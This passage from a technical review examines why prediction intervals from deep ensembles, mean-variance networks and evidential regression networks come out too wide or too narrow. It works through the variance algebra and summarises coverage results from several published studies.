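The formula with 1.96 √S does better, but with five networks and Gaussian deviations its coverage is only about 82%. Coverage is low because S is a fifth too small on average, the centre of the interval is uncertain, and five predictions sometimes lie close together by chance. With 20 networks, coverage rises to about 92%. For five networks, using a t-distribution to allow for a variance estimated from few values would increase the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78.

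This problem is much smaller for a mean-variance ensemble when the noise is large. Most of the interval's width then comes from the average noise variance, and five networks usually give fairly similar estimates of that variance.

### Why averaging calibrated networks makes intervals too wide

Averaging works in the opposite direction to all of these causes. For any observation y, the average squared error of the members splits exactly into two parts:

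(1/M) Σ (y − μ_m)² = (y − μ*)² + S.

The first part is the squared error of the ensemble's prediction. Combining the networks has therefore lowered the squared error by S compared with the average member. Meanwhile, the mixture formula takes the average of the members' variances and raises it by S. If the members are calibrated, so that their predicted variances match their own expected squared errors, the ensemble's variance is too large by

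S + S = 2S.

In the worked example, a single network has an expected squared error of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.50, the sum of the noise, the shared error and its individual deviation. A calibrated network predicts this variance. The ensemble formula adds the spread of 0.20 to get 1.70, but the ensemble's actual expected squared error is 1.30, so its 95% intervals cover 97.5% of new observations. The excess of 0.40 is twice the spread. The 1.50 already includes the individual deviations, most of which averaging removes from the error, and the formula then counts them again as spread.

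A network could produce 1.50 in more than one way. It may underfit, so that its errors on the training points enter the noise variance, as in the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues. Or someone may have corrected each network's widths on held-out data before combining the networks. Recalibration therefore involves a practical choice between correcting the members and correcting the combined ensemble.

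Yang and Yee (2023), in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*, state the result in a more general form. They define a calibration gap as the squared error minus the predicted variance, so a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. They then prove that

gap of the ensemble = average gap of the members − 2S.

Yang and Yee present this as an explanation of why deep ensembles are underconfident, but the equation shows only that an ensemble is less overconfident, or more underconfident, than its average member. In the version of the example where every network predicts the true noise variance of 1, each member has a gap of 1.50 − 1.00 = 0.50. Subtracting 2S = 0.40 leaves 0.10, so the ensemble is still slightly overconfident. Its variance is exactly right only if its members are overconfident by 2S.

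Flexible networks are often overconfident on their own, and combining them reduces this, which helps explain the good reputation of deep ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the advantage of ensembles shrinks once the members are well calibrated. The same pattern appeared earlier in classification, where a model predicts a category and a probability. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) found that ensembles were consistently less confident than their members, which typically harmed calibration when the members were already calibrated or underconfident. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) reached a similar conclusion from theory and experiments on CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled images.

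A single badly trained network can also make the intervals too wide. If four of five networks predict 0 and the fifth predicts 10, the variance of their predictions is 16. With a noise variance of 1, the 95% interval runs from about −6.1 to 10.1. It extends well below −3, where all five networks assign very little probability, because a symmetrical Gaussian approximates such a lopsided mixture poorly.

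### A test with 2 to 16 networks

Yang and Yee discovered the underconfidence when they trained networks to predict six aerodynamic coefficients of a missile, such as the normal force, from five flow conditions, such as speed and angle of attack. A simulation program calculated all 9,800 data points, so the data had practically no measurement noise. They trained mean-variance ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks on 80% of the points and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

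The calibration curves rose further above the diagonal as the ensembles grew. To measure the excess width, Yang and Yee multiplied all the predicted standard deviations by a single factor, chosen to maximize the likelihood of the validation data. A factor below 1 means the original intervals were too wide.

| Networks | Average factor | Range over the six coefficients | Factor if all errors were individual |
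|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.771 | 0.549–1.061 | 0.577 |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.257–0.472 | 0.378 |
| 8 | 0.186 | 0.133–0.270 | 0.258 |
| 16 | 0.135 | 0.088–0.199 | 0.180 |

With 16 networks, the predicted standard deviations were on average more than seven times too large. (The paper's abstract speaks of a trend towards "underestimation of uncertainty", but the results show overestimation, and the body of the paper describes it as such.)

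The last column is a calculation from the 2S result for the case where it has the strongest effect: no noise, no shared error and perfectly calibrated members. If each member's error has variance v, the ensemble's expected squared error is v/M, but its predicted variance is v + v(M − 1)/M. The correct factor is then

1/√(2M − 1).

The measured factors follow a similar course, but the experiment doesn't confirm the ideal case. In that case, the ensemble's typical error would also have to shrink by a factor of 2.8 between 2 and 16 networks, and Yang and Yee found only insignificant differences in accuracy. If the error stayed about the same, the predicted variance would have to rise about 33-fold to account for the fall from 0.771 to 0.135. The expected spread less than doubles over that range, from v/2 to 15v/16.

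Something else must therefore have contributed. A larger ensemble may be more likely to include at least one poorly trained network, whose large variance then enters the average. Or two networks may sometimes agree by chance, producing a few very narrow intervals that would push up the best factor for the smallest ensemble and hide some of its underconfidence elsewhere. Yang and Yee tested neither explanation. Their experiment is good evidence that mean-variance ensembles can be far too wide on nearly noise-free data, but it covers only one problem, and adding networks may not have the same effect on other data.

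### Adding the variation due to finite data

Bootstrapped deep ensembles are meant to measure the error that members share because they learn from the same data. The standard statistical method would be to train each network on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the original data. But such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles perform worse. In the simulations in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, networks trained on resampled data often had a root-mean-square error about 20% higher.

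The bootstrapped version keeps the original ensemble for its predictions and uses retrained copies only to estimate the missing variance:

1. Train five mean-variance networks on the full data set as usual, and save the state of each one after 70% of the training.
2. For each network, simulate a new target at every training input by drawing from the Gaussian that the network predicts there.
3. Go back to the saved state and repeat the last 30% of the training with the simulated targets.
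4. Compare each retrained network with its original. The average squared difference between their predictions estimates the variance due to finite data.

The copy needs to start from the state saved late in training because it will then probably stay close to the original solution, so the difference between the two will mostly reflect the changed targets. A copy trained from a new random start could settle on a quite different solution, and the comparison would then mix the effect of the new start with that of the new data.

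If F is the variance due to finite data and R the variance between networks with different random starts, the variance of the ensemble's average prediction is

F + R/M.

Averaging reduces R but leaves F unchanged, because all the networks share the same data. An ordinary ensemble uses its spread instead, which has an expected value of R(M − 1)/M. The spread leaves out F, which makes the interval too narrow, but it also doesn't include the reduction in R from averaging, which makes the interval too wide.

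With five networks, the two mistakes cancel when F is 60% of R. On simulated data based on the Boston housing data set, the paper estimates R at 1.52 and F at 0.91, so the average prediction has a variance of 0.91 + 1.52/5 = 1.21, close to the expected spread of 1.22. On the simulated concrete data, R is 6.45 and F is 6.02, so the variance of the average is 7.31 but the expected spread is only 5.16. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. That is sensible for the uncertainty of a single network, but the spread of an ensemble can exceed the variance of its average prediction.

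To make a prediction interval, the bootstrapped method draws a random deviation from a t-distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplies it by the square root of F + R/M, and adds it to the average prediction. It then adds Gaussian noise whose variance is the average of the variances the members predict. It repeats this many times and uses the outer quantiles of the results as the ends of the interval. The t-distribution allows for the small number of networks.

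The paper tested the variance estimates on four simulated data sets, where training networks on newly simulated targets gives the true total of F and R. The estimated total was within 5% of the true total on three of them and about 20% too high on the fourth.

The main experiment used simulations based on eight benchmark data sets. For each benchmark, the researchers trained one random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to serve as the true function and another to serve as the true noise variance. They simulated 100 data sets, trained new ensembles on each, and calculated how often the 80% interval at each test input would contain a new observation. The bootstrapped ensembles came closer to 80% coverage on six benchmarks, and the two methods were very similar on the other two. On the concrete data, bootstrapping reduced the typical distance between an input's coverage and 80% from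 about 12 percentage points to 9, and widened the average interval from 21.1 to 22.7. The improvement was modest because most of a prediction interval's width comes from noise, which both methods estimate in the same way.

Training takes 30% longer, and each prediction requires ten evaluations instead of five. The larger limitation is that the method can't detect bias caused by the networks' design, because the retrained copies have the same bias. At some inputs in the simulated Boston data, the bias was large and coverage was poor.

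In the worked example, the bootstrapped variance therefore depends on where the shared error comes from. If it comes from finite data, F is 0.25 and the variance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.30, which is correct. If it comes from the design of the networks, F is zero and the variance is only 1.05, less than the ordinary ensemble's 1.20.

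## What tests of ensemble intervals have found

### Songs and their release years

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the two methods on Year Prediction MSD, a benchmark of about 515,000 songs where the task is to predict a song's release year from measurements of its sound. They built Gaussian intervals at levels from 10% to 90% and counted the test songs whose release years fell inside. Intervals that combined spread and noise contained close to the stated percentage of songs. Intervals based only on the spread of five squared-error networks contained far fewer songs than stated, with the 80% intervals containing only 20%.

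If the errors were Gaussian and every interval was wrong by the same factor, this coverage would mean that the spread-only intervals were a fifth as wide as they should have been. The ensemble's root-mean-square error was 8.9 years, so its typical spread would have been a little under two years. The sound of a song only loosely determines its year, and five networks trained on the same songs learn much the same relationship.

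For the other benchmarks, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report only the negative log-likelihood, but the scores of the spread-only and mean-variance ensembles often differ so much that the cause is clear. On power plant data, the spread-only ensemble scored 35.8 and the mean-variance ensemble 2.79, although their prediction errors were almost identical. The spread-only intervals must have been too narrow, because even intervals ten times too wide would add only about 1.8 to the score. A single mean-variance network scored 2.82, so nearly all of the improvement came from learning the noise rather than from combining networks. The spread-only ensemble still scored 22.0 with ten squared-error networks instead of five.

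The exception was a data set on ship propulsion, where the spread-only ensemble scored −5.68 and the mean-variance ensemble −5.63. Those data come from a simulator, so they contained little noise for the spread-only ensemble to omit.

The song data suit a mean-variance ensemble unusually well because noise accounts for most of the interval's width and hundreds of thousands of examples are available to estimate it. The test is strong evidence against using the ensemble's spread alone on noisy data, but weaker evidence that adding a noise variance gives the right width when only a few hundred examples are available.

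### Forty networks on nine data sets

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, tested 95% intervals on nine benchmarks that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had also used. For each data set, they trained 40 networks that output no noise variance and took the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the 40 predictions as the ends of the interval. These intervals therefore reflect only the spread of the predictions, measured with quantiles instead of a standard deviation.

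They compared it with Gaussian processes, which treat the values of an unknown function at similar inputs as correlated, and with variational inference, which gives each weight in a network a probability distribution instead of a single value. The table shows coverage and, in brackets, the average interval width in standard deviations of the training targets.

| Data set | Ensemble | Gaussian process | Variational inference |
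|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 59% (0.44) | 98% (1.87) | 94% (1.30) |
| Concrete strength | 59% (0.48) | 97% (2.00) | 96% (1.51) |
| Building energy | 87% (0.24) | 89% (1.08) | 98% (0.84) |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 67% (0.55) | 97% (2.38) | 96% (1.67) |
| Ship propulsion | 80% (0.60) | 99.9% (0.34) | 98% (1.31) |
| Power plant | 40% (0.25) | 96% (0.98) | 96% (1.00) |
| Protein structure | 41% (0.68) | 96% (3.21) | 96% (2.95) |
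| Red wine quality | 39% (0.78) | 95% (3.16) | 91% (2.75) |
| Yacht resistance | 92% (0.45) | 97% (1.70) | 98% (0.66) |
| Average | 63% (0.50) | 96% (1.86) | 96% (1.55) |

The number of networks explains only a small part of the ensemble's shortfall. With 40 predictions, the two quantiles are close to the second-lowest and second-highest values. If the true value behaved like one more prediction, it would fall between those two values 37 times in 41, or 90% of the time.

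Omitted noise explains much more, as the wine data show. Tasters' scores depend only partly on the chemical measurements the model receives. A model that ignored those measurements would need intervals about 3.9 standard deviations wide to cover 95% of the scores, and even with them the Gaussian process needed 3.16. The ensemble's intervals were a quarter of that width. If errors are Gaussian, intervals a quarter of the correct width cover 37% of the scores, close to the 39% that Kompa and colleagues measured. The same calculation for the power plant data gives 38%, and the measured coverage was 40%.

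The ensemble did much better on the building data, which come from a simulation program and have less noise. Its coverage was within two percentage points of the Gaussian process's, with intervals less than a quarter as wide. On the ship data, the ensemble's intervals were wider than the Gaussian process's but still covered only 80% of the true values, even though there was hardly any noise for them to leave out. The networks probably made larger errors there and had many of them in common.

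Kompa and colleagues attribute the poor coverage to overly confident and tight intervals. This is accurate for their ensembles of ordinary networks, but it does not apply to the mean-variance ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, whom they cite for the method. They write the models' predictions as f(x) + ε, where ε is the noise, and state that coverage reflects both parts, but their ensemble's intervals leave out ε.

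### Two recipes on the same forest data

In a more recent comparison, accounting for noise made the typical interval about right but still left some intervals much too narrow. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested both methods on estimates of forest biomass in Guaviare, Colombia, derived from laser measurements taken from space. An interval of one standard deviation to either side should cover 68% of the true values. The spread-only ensemble's intervals covered 42%, and those from an ensemble of five mean-variance networks covered 71%.

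The paper also reports the standard deviation of the standardised errors, which should be 1. It was 10.26 for the spread alone and 1.76 with the noise included. By this measure the mean-variance ensemble was clearly overconfident, although its coverage was slightly too high. The two results are compatible if most errors were somewhat smaller than predicted and a few were many times larger. Those few errors matter for 99% intervals but hardly affect coverage at the 68% level.

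The paper calls the mean-variance ensemble overconfident compared with the paper's own model, an attentive neural process, which bases each prediction on nearby measurements. That model's standardised errors had a standard deviation of 0.997, but its one-standard-deviation intervals covered 79%, further from the nominal 68% than the ensemble's. The suggested reason for the ensemble's large misses is plausible: it can learn that some kinds of terrain are hard to predict, but it can't widen the interval at a particular spot when the measurements around that spot disagree.

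### Atomic energies

Omitted noise mattered much less in the tests by Kahle and Zipoli, because their networks learned from quantum-mechanical calculations, which have almost no noise. They trained ensembles of eight networks and used only the spread of the predictions to estimate uncertainty. They plotted errors against the spread and found the slope of the line with 90% of the points below it. If the spread were a correct Gaussian standard deviation, the slope would be 1.645, or about 2 after allowing for the small number of networks. It was 14 for aluminium, 7.7 for water and 1.4 for benzene. The spread was therefore roughly seven to nine times too small for aluminium and four to five times too small for water. For benzene it was slightly too large, if anything, and Kahle and Zipoli describe that ensemble as not overconfident.

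They conclude that ensembles need calibration for each system and each network design. The slopes support this, because a correction factor chosen for aluminium would make the benzene intervals about ten times too wide. The large slopes probably come from errors that all eight networks share. Such errors tend to grow away from the training data, and most of the validation sets contained unfamiliar arrangements of atoms.

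### A bias common to ten networks

Networks in an ensemble can also share large errors on noise-free data without any deliberate change to the test conditions. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms in a simulated crash. The band of two standard deviations around their average should have contained about 95% of the simulated values. Over five held-out crashes, it contained 42% on average and 5% in the worst case. The band narrowed when the networks agreed, so its width evidently depended on the spread of their predictions.

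Nine of the ten networks had average errors between 2.45% and 2.50%. In the worst case, they agreed closely on a deformation that differed from the simulated one through most of the crash. The tenth network had trained badly, with an error of 6.69%, and this failure raised coverage to between 65% and 67% in three of the crashes by widening the band. Five crashes are too few to estimate coverage precisely, and the thousands of values from each crash are not independent tests, but 42% is so far below 95% that there is little doubt coverage fell short.

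### Ensembles against variational networks

In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025) obtained much better results with a spread-only ensemble on calculated energies. They trained five networks on up to 6,330 titanium dioxide structures and tested them on 781 others from the same data set. They compared the ensemble with two kinds of variational network. The standard kind treats the uncertainty of each weight as independent, while the radial kind links the weights through a shared random scale.

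Calibration error here is the root-mean-square gap between the intervals' actual coverage and their nominal level, so an error of 0.10 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. The comparison was also repeated on QM7, a set of 7,165 small organic molecules.

| Training data | Ensemble | Standard variational | Radial variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, energies and forces | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
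| The same, with 20% of the data | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Titanium dioxide, energies only | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| QM7, energies only | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The ensemble was clearly worse calibrated than the radial network with 20% of the titanium dioxide data. With all the data, the difference was 0.04, about as large as the standard deviation between repeated training runs. The abstract correctly lists calibration as an exception to the ensemble's generally better performance, but the conclusion states that the ensemble had the lowest calibration error, which contradicts the results for energies and forces.

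The ranking also depends on whether the networks are trained on forces, the pushes and pulls on each atom. When Farris and colleagues trained only on energies and tested on the same structures, the ensemble had the lowest calibration error and the radial network the highest.

These errors alone don't show whether the intervals were too narrow or too wide, but the average width helps in one case. With the full data and forces included, the spread-only ensemble's average predicted standard deviation was 11 meV per atom, while its root-mean-square error was 9 meV per atom. The root-mean-square predicted deviation is at least as large as the average one, so the predicted variance, averaged over the test set, exceeded the squared error, and the intervals were slightly too wide on average.

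With 20% of the data, the comparison reversed. The average predicted deviation was 46 meV per atom, and the root-mean-square error was 291. The mean absolute error was only 35, so a small number of very large errors accounted for most of the root-mean-square error. The ensemble badly underestimated some of those errors, although most of its intervals may have been wide enough.

For forces, the ensemble's calibration error was 0.26 with the full data, while the variational networks reached 0.45 and 0.51. The largest possible error is about 0.58, which occurs when the intervals at every level contain either all of the true values or none of them. All three methods were therefore poorly calibrated for forces, and networks that gave good intervals for energies did not also give good ones for forces.

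### Members that share most of their weights

Some models described as ensembles have members that share part of one network. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a model that predicts how a four-legged robot will move from one time step to the next. Its five members are output layers on top of a shared network, which contains 89% of each member's parameters. The members can differ only in how they use the information that the shared network extracts.

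For predictions one step ahead, the released model's squared error was 174 times what its spread implied, so its typical error was about 13 times the spread. For ensembles of the same design that the auditors trained themselves, the squared error was 7.6 times what the spread implied. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tested the same robot model, found that separately trained networks came closest to a correct spread, but their errors were still larger than the spread implied.

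The two papers test uncertainty estimated only from the spread of the members' predictions, because the method discards the noise variance that each member predicts. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* reports that the predicted noise standard deviation in the released model was 1,827 times smaller than the error, so adding the noise variance back would not have helped. Including it widens the intervals usefully only if the members have learned to predict a realistic amount of noise.

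Overfitting doesn't seem to explain the narrow spread. In the auditors' own ensembles, the ratio of error to spread was about the same on training trajectories as on held-out ones (0.92 times as high, uncertainty range 0.81 to 1.1). The released model's figures are less certain because they come from 20 trajectories, some of which may have been in its training data.

### How much averaging has to help

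When an ensemble's intervals are based only on the spread of its members' predictions, how much averaging reduces the error shows whether they will be too narrow. The members' average squared error equals the ensemble's squared error plus the spread, measured as variance. The spread therefore matches the ensemble's squared error only if averaging halves the squared error, which lowers the root-mean-square error by 29%. If averaging helps less than that, the spread is too small on average, whether the remaining error comes from noise, limited data or a flaw in the networks' shared design.

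On the song data, the coverage of 20% suggests that the variance among the networks' predictions was about 4% of the squared error, so averaging would have reduced the root-mean-square error by only 2%. For titanium dioxide with the full data, the reported spread implies that the individual networks had a root-mean-square error of at least about 13 meV per atom, compared with 9 for the ensemble. Averaging reduced the error by about a third, enough to make the spread slightly too large for the ensemble's error.

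The severe shortfalls in these tests all came from intervals based on the spread alone. Mean-variance ensembles rely less on averaging to reduce error, because their noise variance can account for errors that the members share. On nearly noise-free data, including this variance can make the intervals too wide. In Yang and Yee's missile simulations, the combined intervals were several times too wide.

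Many papers report the accuracy of single networks and of their ensemble but not the coverage of the ensemble's intervals. If an ensemble's root-mean-square error is only 5% below that of its members, the variance of the members' predictions is about a tenth of their mean squared error, and intervals based only on that variance will be about a third of the correct width.

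## Making an interval from an evidential network, and what makes it too wide or too narrow

### From four outputs to an interval

Amini and colleagues call the four outputs of an evidential network γ, ν, α and β. Together they define a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over the unknown mean μ and variance σ² of an observation:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

μ ~ N(γ, σ²/ν).

On the toy curve at x = 2, where the true height is 8 and the noise variance is 9, a network might output γ = 8, ν = 1, α = 2 and β = 9. Simulating an observation from these outputs takes three draws. The first is a variance from the inverse-gamma distribution, whose average here is 9. The second is a mean from a Gaussian centred on 8, whose variance is the first draw divided by ν. The third is the observation, from a Gaussian with the drawn mean and variance.

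The predicted value is γ. In Bayesian statistics, ν is the number of imaginary observations from which the mean is estimated, and 2α is the number for the variance. Amini and colleagues define the total evidence as 2ν + α, although ν + 2α would fit that interpretation better. The network uses softplus, a smooth function with only positive values, to keep ν and β above 0, and adds 1 to the softplus output for α to keep it above 1.

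The two kinds of uncertainty follow from the averages of this distribution:

aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1)

epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1)).

Averaging over all possible means and variances gives the distribution of the next observation. It is a Student-t distribution centred on γ, with 2α degrees of freedom and squared width

w² = β(1 + ν)/(να).

A Student-t has heavier tails than a Gaussian but approaches one as its degrees of freedom increase. Its variance, w²α/(α − 1), is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variances. A user can therefore take the interval from the Student-t, from a Gaussian with the combined variance, or from a Gaussian with only one of the two variances.

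Labels in published work don't always show which variance the interval uses. Wu, Shi and colleagues, in *The Evidence Contraction Issue in Deep Evidential Regression*, correctly give the total variance as β(1 + ν)/(ν(α − 1)). *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* (2026) labels β/(ν(α − 1)) "total", but this is only the epistemic part, which is 1/(1 + ν) of the total. The mistake omits about 3% of the variance if ν is 0.03 and 90% if ν is 9.

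### Gaussian and Student-t intervals compared

Even with the full variance, the intervals can be too wide. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) trained evidential networks on the toy curve and found that w was about 3, the true standard deviation of the noise, and α was about 2. The combined variance is then 9 × 2/(2 − 1) = 18, so the combined standard deviation is 4.24 instead of 3. If γ is accurate, the two kinds of interval have the following coverage.

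| Nominal level | Gaussian interval | Coverage | Student-t interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | γ ± 2.9 | 66% | γ ± 2.2 | 54% |
| 80% | γ ± 5.4 | 93% | γ ± 4.6 | 87% |
| 90% | γ ± 7.0 | 98% | γ ± 6.4 | 97% |
| 95% | γ ± 8.3 | 99.4% | γ ± 8.3 | 99.4% |

A correct 95% interval would be γ ± 5.9. The Student-t interval is nearly right at the 50% level because the extra variance of a Student-t with four degrees of freedom comes mostly from its tails, whereas a Gaussian with the same variance spreads it over all levels. The two intervals are almost identical at the 95% level, and the Student-t interval is wider beyond it. Changing from a Gaussian to a Student-t therefore corrects the middle of the calibration curve but not its upper end.

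### How the penalty lowers α

The low value of α comes from the training loss. Its first part is the negative log-likelihood of the observed value under the Student-t,

½ log(π/ν) − α log Ω + (α + ½) log((y − γ)²ν + Ω) + log(Γ(α)/Γ(α + ½)),

where Ω = 2β(1 + ν) and Γ is the gamma function. Its second part is the penalty on evidence,

λ |y − γ| (2ν + α).

Earlier work on classification penalized the distance between the predicted distribution and one with zero evidence. Amini and colleagues would have preferred to do the same, but that distance is undefined for the normal-inverse-gamma, and replacing zero with a small amount of evidence made the results extremely sensitive to the amount chosen. They therefore penalized the evidence multiplied by the size of the error, so that high evidence adds little to the loss where the network's predictions are accurate.

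With noisy data, however, even a perfect prediction has errors. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the average absolute error is 2.4 when γ is exactly right, and the penalty keeps pushing α down towards 1. Gaussian noise pushes the other way, because the likelihood improves as α grows and the Student-t becomes more Gaussian. Training settles where the two forces balance, which for plentiful data is where

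ψ(α + ½) − ψ(α) − E[log(1 + (y − γ)²/(2αw²))] = λ E|y − γ|.

Here ψ is the derivative of log Γ and E is the average over observations. The left side is the improvement in log-likelihood from a small increase in α. Solving this equation together with the best w for each α gives the values below, again for noise with a standard deviation of 3.

| λ | α | w | Combined standard deviation | Coverage of the 90% Gaussian interval |
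|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 95% |
| 0.02 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 98% |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 99.9% |
| 0.044 or more | 1 | 2.2 | infinite | 100% |

With λ = 0.01, Meinert and colleagues got an α of about 2, close to the calculated 1.9, and a w of about 3, larger than the calculated 2.5. They mention a small offset between w and the true noise but don't give its size, and training may also have stopped before w reached its best value. The combined standard deviation in their experiment was therefore probably 20% to 41% too large.

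Once λ times the average absolute error exceeds about 0.104, the likelihood no longer keeps α above its lower limit, and the combined variance grows without bound. The Student-t interval stays finite even then, so it is the safer choice when α is low. With α = 1 and w = 2.2, though, its 95% interval is γ ± 9.5, which is too wide, while its 50% interval covers only 45%. A few test cases with α close to 1 are also enough to make the average variance enormous, which may explain the extreme values in the alloy study by Gruich and colleagues.

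The effect of λ depends on the scale of the target, so a value copied from another paper means little without that scale. Converting energies from electronvolts to millielectronvolts multiplies every error by 1,000, so with the same λ the penalty becomes 1,000 times as strong relative to the likelihood. Amini and colleagues used λ = 0.01 on the toy curve and 0.1 for estimating distances from photographs. But the root-mean-square error on the photographs was only 0.024, so λ times the average error was at most 0.0024, a tenth of that product on the toy curve.

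### Why λ = 0 is called overconfident

The calculation above agrees with Amini and colleagues' warning about a large λ. They also warn that λ = 0 gives overconfident estimates, but this does not always happen. Without a penalty and with plenty of Gaussian data, α grows, the Student-t approaches a Gaussian, and the combined standard deviation approaches the correct value of 3.

Their evidence for overconfidence comes from inputs outside the training range of the toy curve, where the epistemic uncertainty fell towards zero as they reduced λ. They considered λ = 0.01 a good value for this problem. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) also saw ν increase during training without a penalty, and a larger ν lowers the estimated epistemic variance. A larger λ therefore protects against intervals that are too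 narrow on unfamiliar inputs, but it makes intervals too wide on familiar ones.

With few data, overfitting can make an evidential network overconfident even on familiar inputs, as it can a mean-variance network. In the earlier linear example with 20 coefficients and 100 observations, the standard deviation learned from the training errors would have to be 22% larger to match the errors on new observations. A penalty that inflates the combined standard deviation by 20%, like λ = 0.01 in the table, would almost cancel this shortfall. Good coverage on a small data set can therefore result from two errors that offset each other, and may disappear when the amount of data changes.

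### Different splits with the same prediction

The likelihood depends on ν and β only through w. Any pair of values that gives the same w fits the data equally well, however many observations there are. With w = 3 and α = 2, these three pairs all predict the same Student-t distribution:

| ν | β | Aleatoric standard deviation | Epistemic standard deviation | 95% coverage, aleatoric only | 95% coverage, epistemic only |
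|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 35% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 95% | 95% |
| 9 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 99% | 62% |

The combined variance is 18 in every row, so an interval based on it doesn't change. An interval based on only one part of the variance can be far too narrow, correct or far too wide, depending on ν, which the observations alone can't determine. This problem affects researchers who use only the epistemic variance, as Gruich and colleagues did.

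Meinert and colleagues proved that the likelihood stays constant if β changes in proportion to ν/(1 + ν). Jürgens and colleagues proved more generally that the predicted distribution does not uniquely determine the network's four outputs. The same degeneracy appears in a physics application, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025). Yet a review, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), presents evidential learning as a way to estimate both uncertainties in a single evaluation. The network outputs both, but the likelihood constrains only their combined effect.

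The penalty contains ν but not β, so it is always lower for pairs with a smaller ν, regardless of the model's actual epistemic uncertainty. At the exact minimum, ν would be zero and all the uncertainty would count as epistemic. This holds for any λ above zero and any number of observations, even on the toy curve, where most of the uncertainty within the training range is noise.

### Fifty runs on the toy curve

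In practice ν doesn't reach zero. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks, each from a different random start, for 500 passes through 1,000 points from the toy curve. As in the original experiment, epistemic uncertainty was high outside the training range and low inside it.

The noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, but the aleatoric estimate peaked at only about 0.7. With w = 3 and α = 2, a value of 0.7 implies a ν of about 0.028, as in the first row of the table. A 95% interval that used this estimate as the noise standard deviation would cover at most about a third of new observations. Amini and colleagues had reported that all the aleatoric estimates were accurate within the training range.

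The explanation that Meinert and colleagues give lies in the course of training:

1. At first the errors are large. The penalty then pushes ν down strongly, since its slope with respect to ν is 2λ|y − γ|. The likelihood also favors a smaller ν at this stage, because that raises w.
2. Eventually w becomes too large. The likelihood now favors a narrower distribution and resists any further fall in ν until w is close to the correct width.
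3. From then on, ν and β can fall together without changing w. But the errors are much smaller by this point, so the penalty pushes only weakly, and training ends long before ν reaches zero.

The final ν depends mainly on the errors in the first few passes through the data. Where the network was slow to learn the curve, ν ended up lower and the epistemic estimate higher. Meinert and colleagues conclude that the estimate reflects how fast the network learned at each point, and that only its relative size can be interpreted.

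They also tried the same kind of penalty with other likelihoods, where ν appears only in the penalty. The optimiser quickly drove ν to practically zero, even with a very small λ, which made the uncertainty estimate useless. The redundancy between ν and β, which makes the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty arbitrary, therefore also slows the fall of ν enough to leave some information in it. The "unreasonable effectiveness" in the paper's title refers to this effect.

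### A different reading of the outputs

Meinert and colleagues propose using w as the aleatoric standard deviation and 1/√ν as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. In the 50 runs, w was close to the true noise of 3, so the Gaussian interval γ ± 1.96w would have covered about 95% of new observations. But with λ = 0.01, the best-fitting w is 2.5, and the same interval would cover only about 90%.

The other measure, 1/√ν, is the ratio of the original epistemic standard deviation to the original aleatoric one. It has no units, so it can't be added to w to widen the interval. A ν of 0.028 gives a ratio of about 6, whether the target is an energy or a price. The ratio can only indicate where the prediction is less reliable than elsewhere.

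Meinert and colleagues repeated the test on photographs with these new definitions. The original epistemic standard deviation was nearly equal to w, the width of the whole predicted distribution, so in this case it was barely a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The two are close when ν is small and α is moderately large, because the epistemic variance is w² multiplied by α/(α − 1) and divided by 1 + ν, and both factors are then close to 1. The other measure, 1/√ν, was less helpful. An ordinary mean-variance network gave a well-calibrated standard deviation on this task after 26,000 training steps. By 45,000 steps, its calibration was worse but it was better at distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar images.

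### Comparison with retraining on new data

If the data don't determine the split, some other standard is needed to judge it. Jürgens and colleagues propose a reference distribution for any given amount of data. It is the distribution of predictions at the same input from many ordinary mean-variance networks, each trained on a separately drawn training set of that size. An evidential network's distribution over μ and σ² should resemble this reference distribution.

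The linear example gives an idea of the size to expect. When a model with 20 coefficients is fitted to 1,000 observations with a noise variance of 9, its predictions have an average variance across data sets of 9 × 20/1,000 = 0.18, or a standard deviation of 0.42. The epistemic standard deviation implied by the aleatoric peak in Meinert and colleagues' runs is 4.2, ten times as large. A neural network's predictions may vary more than those of this linear model, but their variance across data sets must shrink as the data accumulate, and nothing in the evidential loss makes its estimate shrink at the same rate.

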